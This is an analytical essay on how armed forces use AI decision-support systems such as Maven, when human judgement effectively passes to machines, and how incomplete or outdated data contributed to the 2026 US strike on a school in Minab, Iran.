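# Transferring military judgement to machines trained on incomplete, biased or context-insensitive data

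## How armed forces use AI to support decisions

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data to give a person information, forecasts or recommendations for a decision. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence, propose targets, forecast supplies and draft plans, and a growing number of the systems use artificial intelligence (AI). People usually still make the formal decision, but part of the judgement behind it can pass to the software, because a commander choosing from a ranked list of targets sees only the targets the software selected, in the order it ranked them. This matters most when the data a system was trained on, or the data it analyses, is incomplete, biased or from a setting unlike the one where the fighting is.

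*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when specialists wrote the rules by hand as intricate decision trees. With machine learning, developers now give a system large amounts of data and let it extract the patterns. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes between systems that describe (flagging a vehicle in a video), predict (where enemy troops will move) and prescribe (which target to attack, or how). A single system can do one or more of these.

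### What the software does

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, July 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines an AI decision-support system by six functions. The system ingests data, generates information for its users, lets them build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares what it holds and connects to other systems.

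Ingesting means taking in sensor reports, imagery, weather, unit positions, supply records, briefings and sometimes social media, and linking them in a knowledge base that updates as new material arrives. Generating means using this knowledge base to produce information suited to each user's role. An air defender sees airborne objects that might pose a threat and the friendly units able to intercept them. A logistics planner sees which units are most likely to run short of ammunition, and a theatre commander sees unusual enemy behaviour with suggestions for deterring it. Enabling means letting users arrange their own dashboards, charts and workflows to suit the task.

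The other three functions pass information to people and other systems. Once someone has made a decision, the system automates the paperwork, such as a correctly formatted order to a particular unit. It shares parts of the knowledge base with other authorised users, filtering by security classification and summarising where bandwidth is short. It also connects to older military systems, so nobody has to retype coordinates. The US Army's version of Maven Smart System, the best-known platform of this kind, exchanges data directly with the software that controls Army and Marine artillery. A summary that omits a caveat or a filter that withholds a report can shape a decision, although public debate tends to focus on how these systems generate targets.

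### How a model learns, and what its score means

An army that wants to find missile launchers in satellite images can train a model, a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. People first collect images and mark the launchers in each one; these marks are called labels. The model starts with arbitrary numerical settings and makes a guess for each image. A training procedure compares the guess with the label and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the settings capture patterns of shape, shadow and background that go along with the label "launcher". The procedure does not distinguish patterns that make something a launcher from those that merely tended to appear in the same pictures. Maven's image models learned from millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core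 military system*.

Such a model usually gives each output a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly the input matches the patterns it learned for that label. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that a launcher is there only if about ninety of every hundred detections with that score turn out to be launchers. Engineers call a model that meets this condition calibrated, and a model that is calibrated on desert images may not be on images of forest. The score also covers only the question the model learned to answer, not whether the photograph is a week old or whether civilians live next door.

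Somebody must also choose a threshold, the score above which a detection appears on an analyst's screen. Raising it reduces false alarms but hides more real launchers.

A model's training data are the examples it learns from before use, and its operational data are the records, images and signals it receives in use. Either can be flawed when the other is sound. A well-trained model given a five-year-old photograph of a barracks may label the building correctly for the day of the photograph, although a clinic has since moved in. More training would not help, because the operational data are at fault. A model given a sharp image taken the same morning may still miss a launcher, or label it a lorry, because its training data contained no launchers of that type.

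These problems need different remedies. In *Written Statement for the Record*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer describes planned regional computing centres that would fine-tune models (train them further) on local equipment and dialects (Stanley, 2026). This would help with the unfamiliar launcher but not with the old photograph.

### From sensor to strike

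Military doctrines divide targeting differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: commanders set the goals; staff identify and list targets and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result. In their view, using AI to set goals is still more hope than practice, though war games run with AI may influence the goals indirectly. AI systems are reportedly already used to identify targets, for example by finding people whose patterns of life resemble those of existing suspects. During a mission, they can track a chosen target and indicate which weapon is available, and afterwards they can help to estimate the damage.

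Officers also describe this work with the observe-orient-decide-act loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat decisions. A fighter takes in the situation, interprets it, chooses and acts, which changes the situation and starts the loop again. Wood and colleagues place decision support mainly in the first three steps. Public demonstrations described in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, show that Maven now reaches the fourth step as well.

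At the observing stage, drones, satellites and radars send feeds, and image models draw a yellow box round each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. To orient, an analyst can check the machine's label against other sources on a single map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before such tools people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. To decide, the user selects a detected target, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, using constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that, in the Army, Maven sends the target information and the fire order to an artillery unit once a person has approved them. Sensors record the effect, providing data for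 the next round.

Planned air strikes in the US system still follow a 72-hour cycle whose timelines date from the Vietnam War. The cycle allots 12 hours to guidance, 24 to developing and ranking targets, 30 (partly overlapping) to matching weapons and aircraft to targets, and 6 to writing the order that tasks every sortie of the day. Staff have done much of the target listing in spreadsheets and slides, and different commands' versions stop matching over time. The Air Force has newer digital tools, some with AI, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found none that appears to manage the whole cycle. They consider getting access to the data, much of which is held in individual units' files, harder than writing the software.

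### Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 because drones were sending back more video than anyone could watch. Analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days searching it for tiny anomalies, Stanley recalled. The Pentagon's engineers hoped that image models could alert analysts as soon as something of interest appeared. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The project grew from video labelling into Maven Smart System, a general map and command platform. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites.

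Maven's reputation comes from its use by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps's first experiment with the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 Maven was central to its targeting. Most accounts now repeat a comparison from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), that about 20 people did targeting work that took 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. But this compares a series of exercises with a real war, and it doesn't measure how often either group chose the wrong target.

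Use of Maven spread quickly after that. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a new contract in May 2024 would extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. A year later the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then managed the image models, reported 20,000 active users. Every combatant command had licences by early 2026. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to all its commands, including the reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) adds that the Marines had already replaced their manual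 process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Maven now also uses more kinds of data. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists troop records, logistics and supply-chain status alongside drone video and satellite imagery.

Much of the growth in 2026 came with the war against Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Terrill reports that officials credit Maven with helping them to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Stanley told the conference Harper covered that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures come from the department that runs the programme. They count strikes and don't show how many of the objects hit had been labelled correctly.

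Large language models are a later addition. They learn from broad collections of web pages, books and code, whereas image models learn a specific task from labelled pictures, and they produce text. In Maven they let analysts ask questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of image detections and develop possible courses of action. An unnamed official told Manson that they multiply targeting speed by five, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude has filled this role. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over terms of use. The label requires defence vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic has challenged it in court.

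In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition with stable long-term funding, by the end of September, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Allies are also buying Maven. NATO acquired a version in 2025, and *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that Poland had signed a contract. The five-year contract is worth about $300 million and covers every branch of the Polish armed forces, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*.

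### Other countries' systems, and autonomous weapons

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name several counterparts to Maven in other countries. Ukraine's Delta combines intelligence from many sources to support military decisions. Israel's Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and its Lavender reportedly marks individuals as suspected militants. China is experimenting with decision support at the tactical and strategic levels.

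These systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two partly by when they are used, since autonomous weapons operate only during a mission and decision support can be used in every phase of targeting. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Palantir relies on this distinction when it says, according to Newsmax, that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

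The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is less firm in the field. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages the target itself. Both modes use the same missiles and radar, so the same battery can count as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, depending on its settings and its crew's orders.

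## What it means to hand judgement to a machine

In the Patriot's manual mode a person presses the button, but that alone doesn't show how much of the decision was theirs. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which correspond roughly to observing, orienting, deciding and acting in Boyd's loop.

### Prediction and judgement

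Prediction means filling in unknown information from known data. A model that labels a shape in a photograph as a launcher is predicting in this sense, even though the label doesn't concern the future. Judgement means deciding what matters, what counts as enough evidence and what to do, given aims, law and circumstances. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe it in economists' terms as specifying payoffs, which means setting out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, are a military example.

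Their argument rests on prices. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter, because the two go together. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect more demand for human judgement, since someone has to say what follows from each new prediction. They make an exception for judgement that people can specify in advance. If a commander can write down exactly when an action should follow, one act of judgement covers thousands of cases and a machine can carry them out. How well this works depends on the data and on the difficulty of the judgement:

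| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay think that war rarely offers the plentiful data and clear goals that let machines replace people. Information from combat is patchy and unreliable, and an enemy who learns what a model is good at has a strong reason to act differently. Lindsay adds in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI benefits from institutions that war may lack, and in *The More Dismal Science* (2024) lists currencies, contracts and courts. A clear goal with sparse data is especially treacherous, because an order such as "destroy the launchers" makes a task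 look ready for automation when the data can't support it.

In March 2026, during the war against Iran, Lindsay repeated in an essay republished by Georgia Tech (2026) that military AI makes people more important. But armed forces may not provide the people they need. If a headquarters receives ten times as many predictions with the same number of officers, they have a tenth of the time to judge each one. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) also questions whether prediction and judgement will stay separate. In Boyd's account, commanders' experience and culture shape what they observe, so software that filters their observations is already involved in the judgement.

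### Delegation and transfer in practice

Judgement passes to a machine when the machine's output leads to action without anyone independently weighing a question that orders, doctrine or law required a person to weigh. This can happen whether or not anyone authorised it. An output that only influences a commander doesn't qualify, because the commander still weighs the question. Software that picks the colours on a map doesn't qualify either, because nobody had a duty to weigh that choice.

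Some transfers are authorised delegation, in which a person with the authority to do so decides in advance that a machine will settle a class of questions, within limits. Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons this way. People choose the types of target beforehand, sometimes as early as the design stage, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, lists limits that states might impose on the types of target and on the duration, area and number of engagements. It also says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

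There is a good case for some delegation. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgement as a limited resource that is depleted by use and restored by rest. A commander whose judgement is depleted can take a nap, or let interceptors launch automatically on pre-set triggers and save her attention for harder decisions.

In other cases the rules still assign the decision to a person, who signs off on it, but the machine's output determines it. Judgement has then been transferred in practice, even if nobody intended it. French and Lisa Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, consider this unintended overriding of human decisions a serious and underappreciated risk. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver".

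### The judgement inside a recommendation

Someone has to define each label in the training data. According to unnamed sources whose account Fortune (2024) could not verify, the dataset behind Israel's Lavender included some Palestinian civil defence workers. If they served as examples of militants, whoever defined that label had decided who counts as a militant before any officer saw a name.

A threshold implies a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a launcher, *F* the harm done by striking something else, and *M* the harm done by leaving a real launcher alone. Striking has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*) × *F* is smaller than *p* × *M*, that is, when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold should be 0.5. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, it should be 0.9. A technician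 who leaves the threshold at 0.5 has in effect treated striking a family's house as no worse than missing a launcher, perhaps without knowing it. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) describes more generally how complex legal and ethical judgements become numeric thresholds.

Ranking targets requires a judgement about which are most important. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can have Maven list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and rank them by strategic importance. If staff have time to examine only the first 300 entries, the ranking determines which targets nobody looks at.

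It also matters whether a person must approve an attack or can only veto it, because with only a veto, the people on the list are attacked if that person does nothing. French and Lindsay recall that in 2003 US Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft that the system had misidentified as Iraqi rockets. The soldiers could have vetoed the system's choice but were unwilling to do so.

Reviewers have the most trouble noticing what the screen leaves out. A list of targets doesn't include the option of waiting until tomorrow or asking the unit that patrolled the street last week, and reviewers can't question an omission they don't know about.

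Most of these judgements originate with people rather than the machine. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* points out that every such system reflects people's values, priorities and design decisions. A commander who uses one therefore hands part of the judgement to its developers, who may have made their choices years earlier with a different war in mind.

### A test, and four cases

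One way to test whether judgement has been transferred is to ask whether the person could have reached a different decision on grounds that do not come from the system. To do so, the person needs time, the authority to refuse, and independent evidence, such as what they can see themselves, a radio call or a report that the system never processed. A low confidence score is not independent because it comes from the same model, and neither is a second screen that draws on the same database.

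Suppose a weather forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of low cloud over an airfield. The commander still decides whether the mission is worth the risk, and can ask a pilot who has just landed. If a standing order cancels all flights whenever the forecast exceeds 60 per cent, the commander no longer makes that decision. This is authorised delegation, and whoever wrote the order weighed the risk in advance.

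A homing torpedo changes course to follow noise from a target. The officer who fires it can hold back for reasons of her own, such as a report of a merchant ship nearby, so the decision to fire passes the test. After launch, the torpedo's sensors determine which noise it follows. This too is authorised delegation, and its safety depends on whether noise in that stretch of water reliably indicates an enemy.

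When people approve a ranked target list item by item, the procedure alone doesn't show whether they or the machine made the judgement. One analyst may check an entry against that morning's imagery and a separate source, then strike it out, while another may have no time to check. One source quoted in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was male. At that rate a list of 37,000 names, the highest figure Fortune gives, would take one person about 206 hours. The check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man whom it had wrongly marked as a militant. If the account is right, the judgement of whether a man was a militant had passed to the machine. The Israeli military's reply, quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using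 AI to target thousands in Gaza*, was that analysts must independently verify each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) locates the dispute in what happens after the machine's first analysis, and whether anyone does a second.

Bulk approval fails the test for every name on the list. According to Longreads' extract, the army gave "sweeping approval" early in the war for officers to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to examine the raw intelligence. On this account, someone senior judged the whole list good enough, and nobody had to weigh any individual's case. The torpedo was also authorised, but an officer can know a good deal about the shipping in one patrol area, whereas nobody can know much about tens of thousands of individuals. Authorisation also doesn't make a transfer lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make the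 legal determinations.

The test can miss cases where judgement has moved to the machine, because a person may have independent grounds and not use them. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In French and Lindsay's account, the ship's Aegis system had misidentified the aircraft as a fighter, although the aircraft was broadcasting civilian radar and radio signals. The command crew of eighteen could have reached a different decision, but none of them disagreed with the computer. Passing the test therefore shows only that a person had a chance to exercise judgement, although failing it is strong evidence that judgement has moved.

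### The argument in four premises

The worry about machines that learn from poor data can be set out as follows:

1. Some military decisions turn on context.
2. The system's data misrepresents that context.
3. Reviewers do not reliably notice.
4. Errors therefore pass into action, at greater speed and scale than before.

The first three claims have to be true of the same decisions. Bad data about a choice that doesn't depend on context does not cause this kind of harm, and neither does careless review of sound data. Even when all three hold for the same decisions, they establish only that some errors get through, so the claim about speed and scale needs separate evidence.

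One objection to the first premise is that commanders can write the relevant context into rules beforehand, such as no-strike zones and pre-set triggers. These rules work for the situations commanders foresee. Goldfarb and Lindsay draw a comparison with medicine, where some diagnoses imply a single treatment, while for others, such as diabetes or depression, the treatment depends on the patient.

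The Strategist's *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (2024) illustrates the second premise with a model that learned to recognise soldiers partly by what they do, and mistakes farmers digging a drainage ditch for troops digging a trench. The best objection is that bad records mislead human planners too. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people. Klare cites a preliminary assessment that intelligence maps didn't show that the site, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI played a part. The objection bears on whether machines do worse than people, but the machine's data is still flawed either way.

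There is some evidence against the third premise. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, found in a study of 81 Australian cadets that reviewers who can see the scene for themselves may ignore a wrong label. But the cadets watched the person on video before choosing whether to shoot, which gave them independent grounds for their decision that a list of names does not provide.

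The fourth answers the objection that commanders, not software, determine how much force an army uses. Lindsay's 2026 essay suggests that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably contributed more to civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias (relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants). He may well be right about Gaza, but faster targeting lets an army use more force under the same rules. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports an objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour in the Iran campaign, or one every 3.6 seconds.

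Software that identifies targets more accurately than a human staff can still cause more wrongful strikes if it proposes many more targets. The number of wrongful strikes is the number of proposed targets, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong ones that reviewers miss. Suppose a staff proposes 34 targets a day, 10 per cent are wrong and reviewers miss half of those. That makes 1.7 wrongful strikes a day. Now suppose software proposes 340, roughly the daily rate of US strikes in Iran, and only 5 per cent are wrong. If reviewers still miss half of those, there are 8.5 wrongful strikes a day, five times as many. All the figures except the 340 are invented, and the software would cause fewer wrongful strikes than the staff if it proposed no more targets than they did.

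### Should AI only generate options?

French and Lindsay propose using AI to generate options while leaving decisions to people. They want it to counter the stress of combat, which narrows attention and makes people see only two choices where there are more. At Haditha in Iraq in 2005, US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians. A later analysis found that the Marines had missed visual cues, including a car that rode too high to be full of explosives. Software might have reported that the car appeared to be civilian and wasn't carrying a heavy load, or reminded the Marines of their rules of engagement. French and Lindsay insist that the system must never present just one course of action, because it would then become "the voice of authority".

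The objection is that choosing the options is itself judgement. A program that offers three ways to bomb a building satisfies the condition, even though it leaves out the option of not bombing it. The message about the car is less neutral than it looks, because it depends on a label, a threshold and a choice of which facts to pass on. Wording matters too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites psychological studies in which describing the same information as a gain or a loss changed what people decided.

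Human staffs have always drawn up the commander's options, as defenders can point out, but a commander can ask a staff officer what she left out and why, and the officer may know the place. The proposal is much stronger if the commander can also choose something that isn't on the list, and has the time and outside information to think of it. Always including the option to hold fire would deal with the example of the building, though somebody would still have to choose the other options.

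## Incomplete data: missing, outdated and disconnected records

Data is incomplete when relevant facts are missing, out of date or inaccessible to the system, and it can then misrepresent the context. For example, nobody may have counted the families living beside a barracks. Somebody may have counted them in 2014, but half have moved since. Or an aid agency may have a current count in a spreadsheet that the targeting software can't read.

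Each gap calls for different work. An army has to collect missing facts, with a satellite pass or a source on the ground. It has to check outdated facts again, and repeat the check a year or two later. A fact held in the wrong system needs only a link between the two systems, but that link can be hard to arrange, depending on which agencies own the systems and who has clearance for both.

Updating old target data can take a long time. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that in the mid-2010s, US target data on Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old because the country had been a low priority. Some intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the agencies set out to update several thousand targets there. Even with new satellite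 imagery, they needed more than a year to update the critical information. Armed forces tend to keep their records most up to date where they expect to fight, so a war that starts at short notice is likely to start with outdated records.

### Why a gap seldom looks like a gap

A target database lists each site's name, category and coordinates, and mapping software draws the symbol for that category. The symbol for a naval base looks the same whether an analyst confirmed the category yesterday or nobody has checked it since 2013, unless the software is designed to show the record's age.

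Missing records are hard to spot. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and mosques. If a building isn't on the list, either someone checked it and found nothing to protect, or nobody checked. Software that compares a target with the list returns "no match" in both cases. Treating anything missing from a database as false is what computer scientists call the closed-world assumption. It works for an airline's passenger list because the airline decides who is on the flight, but it works badly for a no-strike list because nobody notifies the Pentagon when a school opens in Iran.

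Designers can make software lower its confidence in a record as the record ages. Suppose an analyst was 95 per cent sure of a building's use at the last check, and 1 per cent of such buildings change use each year. After *t* years, the probability that the label is still correct is roughly 0.95 × 0.99ᵗ, or 0.89 after seven years and 0.86 after ten. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for striking is 0.9, and the probability falls below it after about five and a half years without any new information. These numbers are invented, and real rates of change would differ between a runway and an office block. Most software that shows a label without its age in effect sets the rate of change at zero.

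### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. Its building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. A wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times, which puts the school less than 100 yards from the base. By 2016 the school also had its own entrance. It had a website and was active on social media. Girls and boys studied there in separate rooms, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), though many reports call it a girls' school. Some pupils were children of IRGC officers and others came from local families.

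The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the Pentagon's basic records on foreign military sites, had labelled the building a legitimate target. Just Security traces that label to when the building was still part of the base.

In 2019, seven years before the strike, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and noted this in a digital tool. A US official told Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The tool had no link to the official database the US uses to develop strike targets, the Los Angeles Times' sources said, and the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the database.

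The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and couldn't meet current needs. Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is meant to automate more of the work, but the full changeover is years behind schedule and both systems are in use. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, after the strike. According to the Los Angeles Times, the new text still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for all target and no-strike lists. One wrong entry can therefore put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list, and comparing the two lists will not reveal the mistake.

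Old imagery is only a partial explanation for the strike, though it is the usual one. Targeting officials reportedly used pictures that were seven years old, which would date them to 2019. The wall and the separate entrance were there by 2016, so if the reported age is right, the pictures already showed the change. In that case, the label was more out of date than the pictures, and either nobody compared the two or nobody understood what the wall meant. There were also more recent pictures, including one from December 2025 that appears to show many people playing in the school yard, according to CNN's reporting as relayed for China's Xinhua news agency by 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*.

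### The last days before the war

Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Senior Pentagon officials kept pressing officers for more targets, so analysts first updated the records for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets. They left fixed sites until later, and Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that many went largely unverified.

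That order of work makes sense if the main fear is missing the enemy, because launchers move and a missile aimed with an old record is wasted. But old records of fixed sites are more dangerous for civilians. A missile aimed at a building with a ten-year-old record will still hit it, though the building may now be occupied by entirely different people.

Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that the MIDB and MARS databases both carried warnings that some Iranian target records were out of date and needed review. Two of them said that senior commanders went ahead for "expediency", according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A commander can learn from such a warning that a record is old, but not that the building is now a school. If hundreds of other records carry the same warning, it gives him little help in choosing which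 to check first.

Doctrine also provides for an optional check called target vetting. Once a command has its target list, the commander may order officials to assess the intelligence behind each target, including any new imagery and any disagreement about what the site is. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". US Central Command reviewed targets beforehand, but it remains unclear whether it started the vetting process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

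The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked on civilian harm. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one and that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. If the assessment took, say, five twelve-hour days, one person checking 1,000 targets would have had 3.6 minutes for each, while ten people sharing the list would have had 36 minutes, long enough to look up a building. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also made deep cuts to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at the direction of Congress in 2022. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which people at the Pentagon already knew were out of date.

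Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders still took part in reviewing the target, and officials familiar with the inquiry said that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. More reviewers help only if they have different evidence. Suppose each of five reviewers misses a wrong label one time in five. If they work from separate evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, all five miss it about three times in 10,000. If they all rely on the same database row, all five miss it about as often as a single reviewer would.

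Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 am on 28 February, a Saturday and a school day. Teachers in Minab telephoned parents to collect their children, and some parents had done so before the missiles arrived. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound and collapsed the school. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck it, though Associated Press could not verify the number.

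Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Amnesty International counts 156, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175 people had died. Several outlets cite Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, but Associated Press gives 168 as state media's figure for all the dead. Some reports may therefore have mistaken a total for a count of children. The Los Angeles Times reports nearly 200 dead. Airwars' figure has the firmest basis because the group identified victims by name.

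### Human error, software or haste

Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably a common wartime human error rather than a technological one. Washington Post (2026) reporting also pointed to an intelligence error on the target list.

Albergotti (2026) went further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor. His sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the analysts who build target lists before a war. By their account, the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Much of the report describes how the US normally chooses such targets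 and what reviewers would have done. It is good evidence about where the bad record came from, but weaker evidence about how staff used Maven in the final days. Defense One (2026) drew a different lesson from the same preliminary findings, that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step.

Bloomberg gave a fuller account in September, when it reported on the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Investigators found that faulty intelligence, dated imagery and heavy dependence on AI had all contributed. According to Hindustan Times, some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This is much stronger evidence that AI played a role than anything available in March, but it comes from officials describing a document that the Pentagon had not released by late September. It doesn't show that Maven picked the school,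 or that the strike would not have happened without Maven.

According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that others were responsible for the data and for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. This may well be an accurate description of the product, and it is compatible with what the investigators reportedly found. If the software wasn't meant to check for stale intelligence but the staff believed it was, then nobody was checking for it.

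The September account is harder to reconcile with CNN's July report that the databases carried warnings. If MIDB and MARS already flagged old records, it is unclear why staff would need Maven to do so. The warnings may have stayed in the databases and not appeared on the Maven screens that other staff used. Or senior commanders may have known about the warnings, and the people below them may have assumed that someone had dealt with the problem. These possibilities would require different fixes, and only the inquiry's evidence could show which is correct.

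A UN fact-finding mission put more weight on recklessness, reporting on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime and that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". Murals on the outside walls, school signs and a playground had made the building's use plain, and this information was public before the attack, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission is an investigative body, not a court. It also found that the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, the outdated label only partly explains the strike. The commander's supposed presence might explain an attack on the compound, but it would not by itself explain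 why the school was one of the missiles' aim points.

The military's handling of the aftermath has left further gaps. US forces normally assess a notable strike in three stages, ending with a thorough review of all the imagery and other intelligence, usually by the DIA. The first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike and indicated that the US was responsible. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that nobody had ordered the third by early July. His sources said that Central Command had also restricted what investigators learned from interviews, including about a disconnected record, to a handful of officers, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used it. A US official answered that the independent inquiry, which reached Central Command in April, was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay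 came from failures going back years.

### Whether judgement passed to a machine

The failure at Minab was in the operational data, not the training data. None of these accounts suggests that a model misidentified a current image of the school as a barracks because of its training. Training Maven's image models on more photographs of schools would not have changed the record in MIDB.

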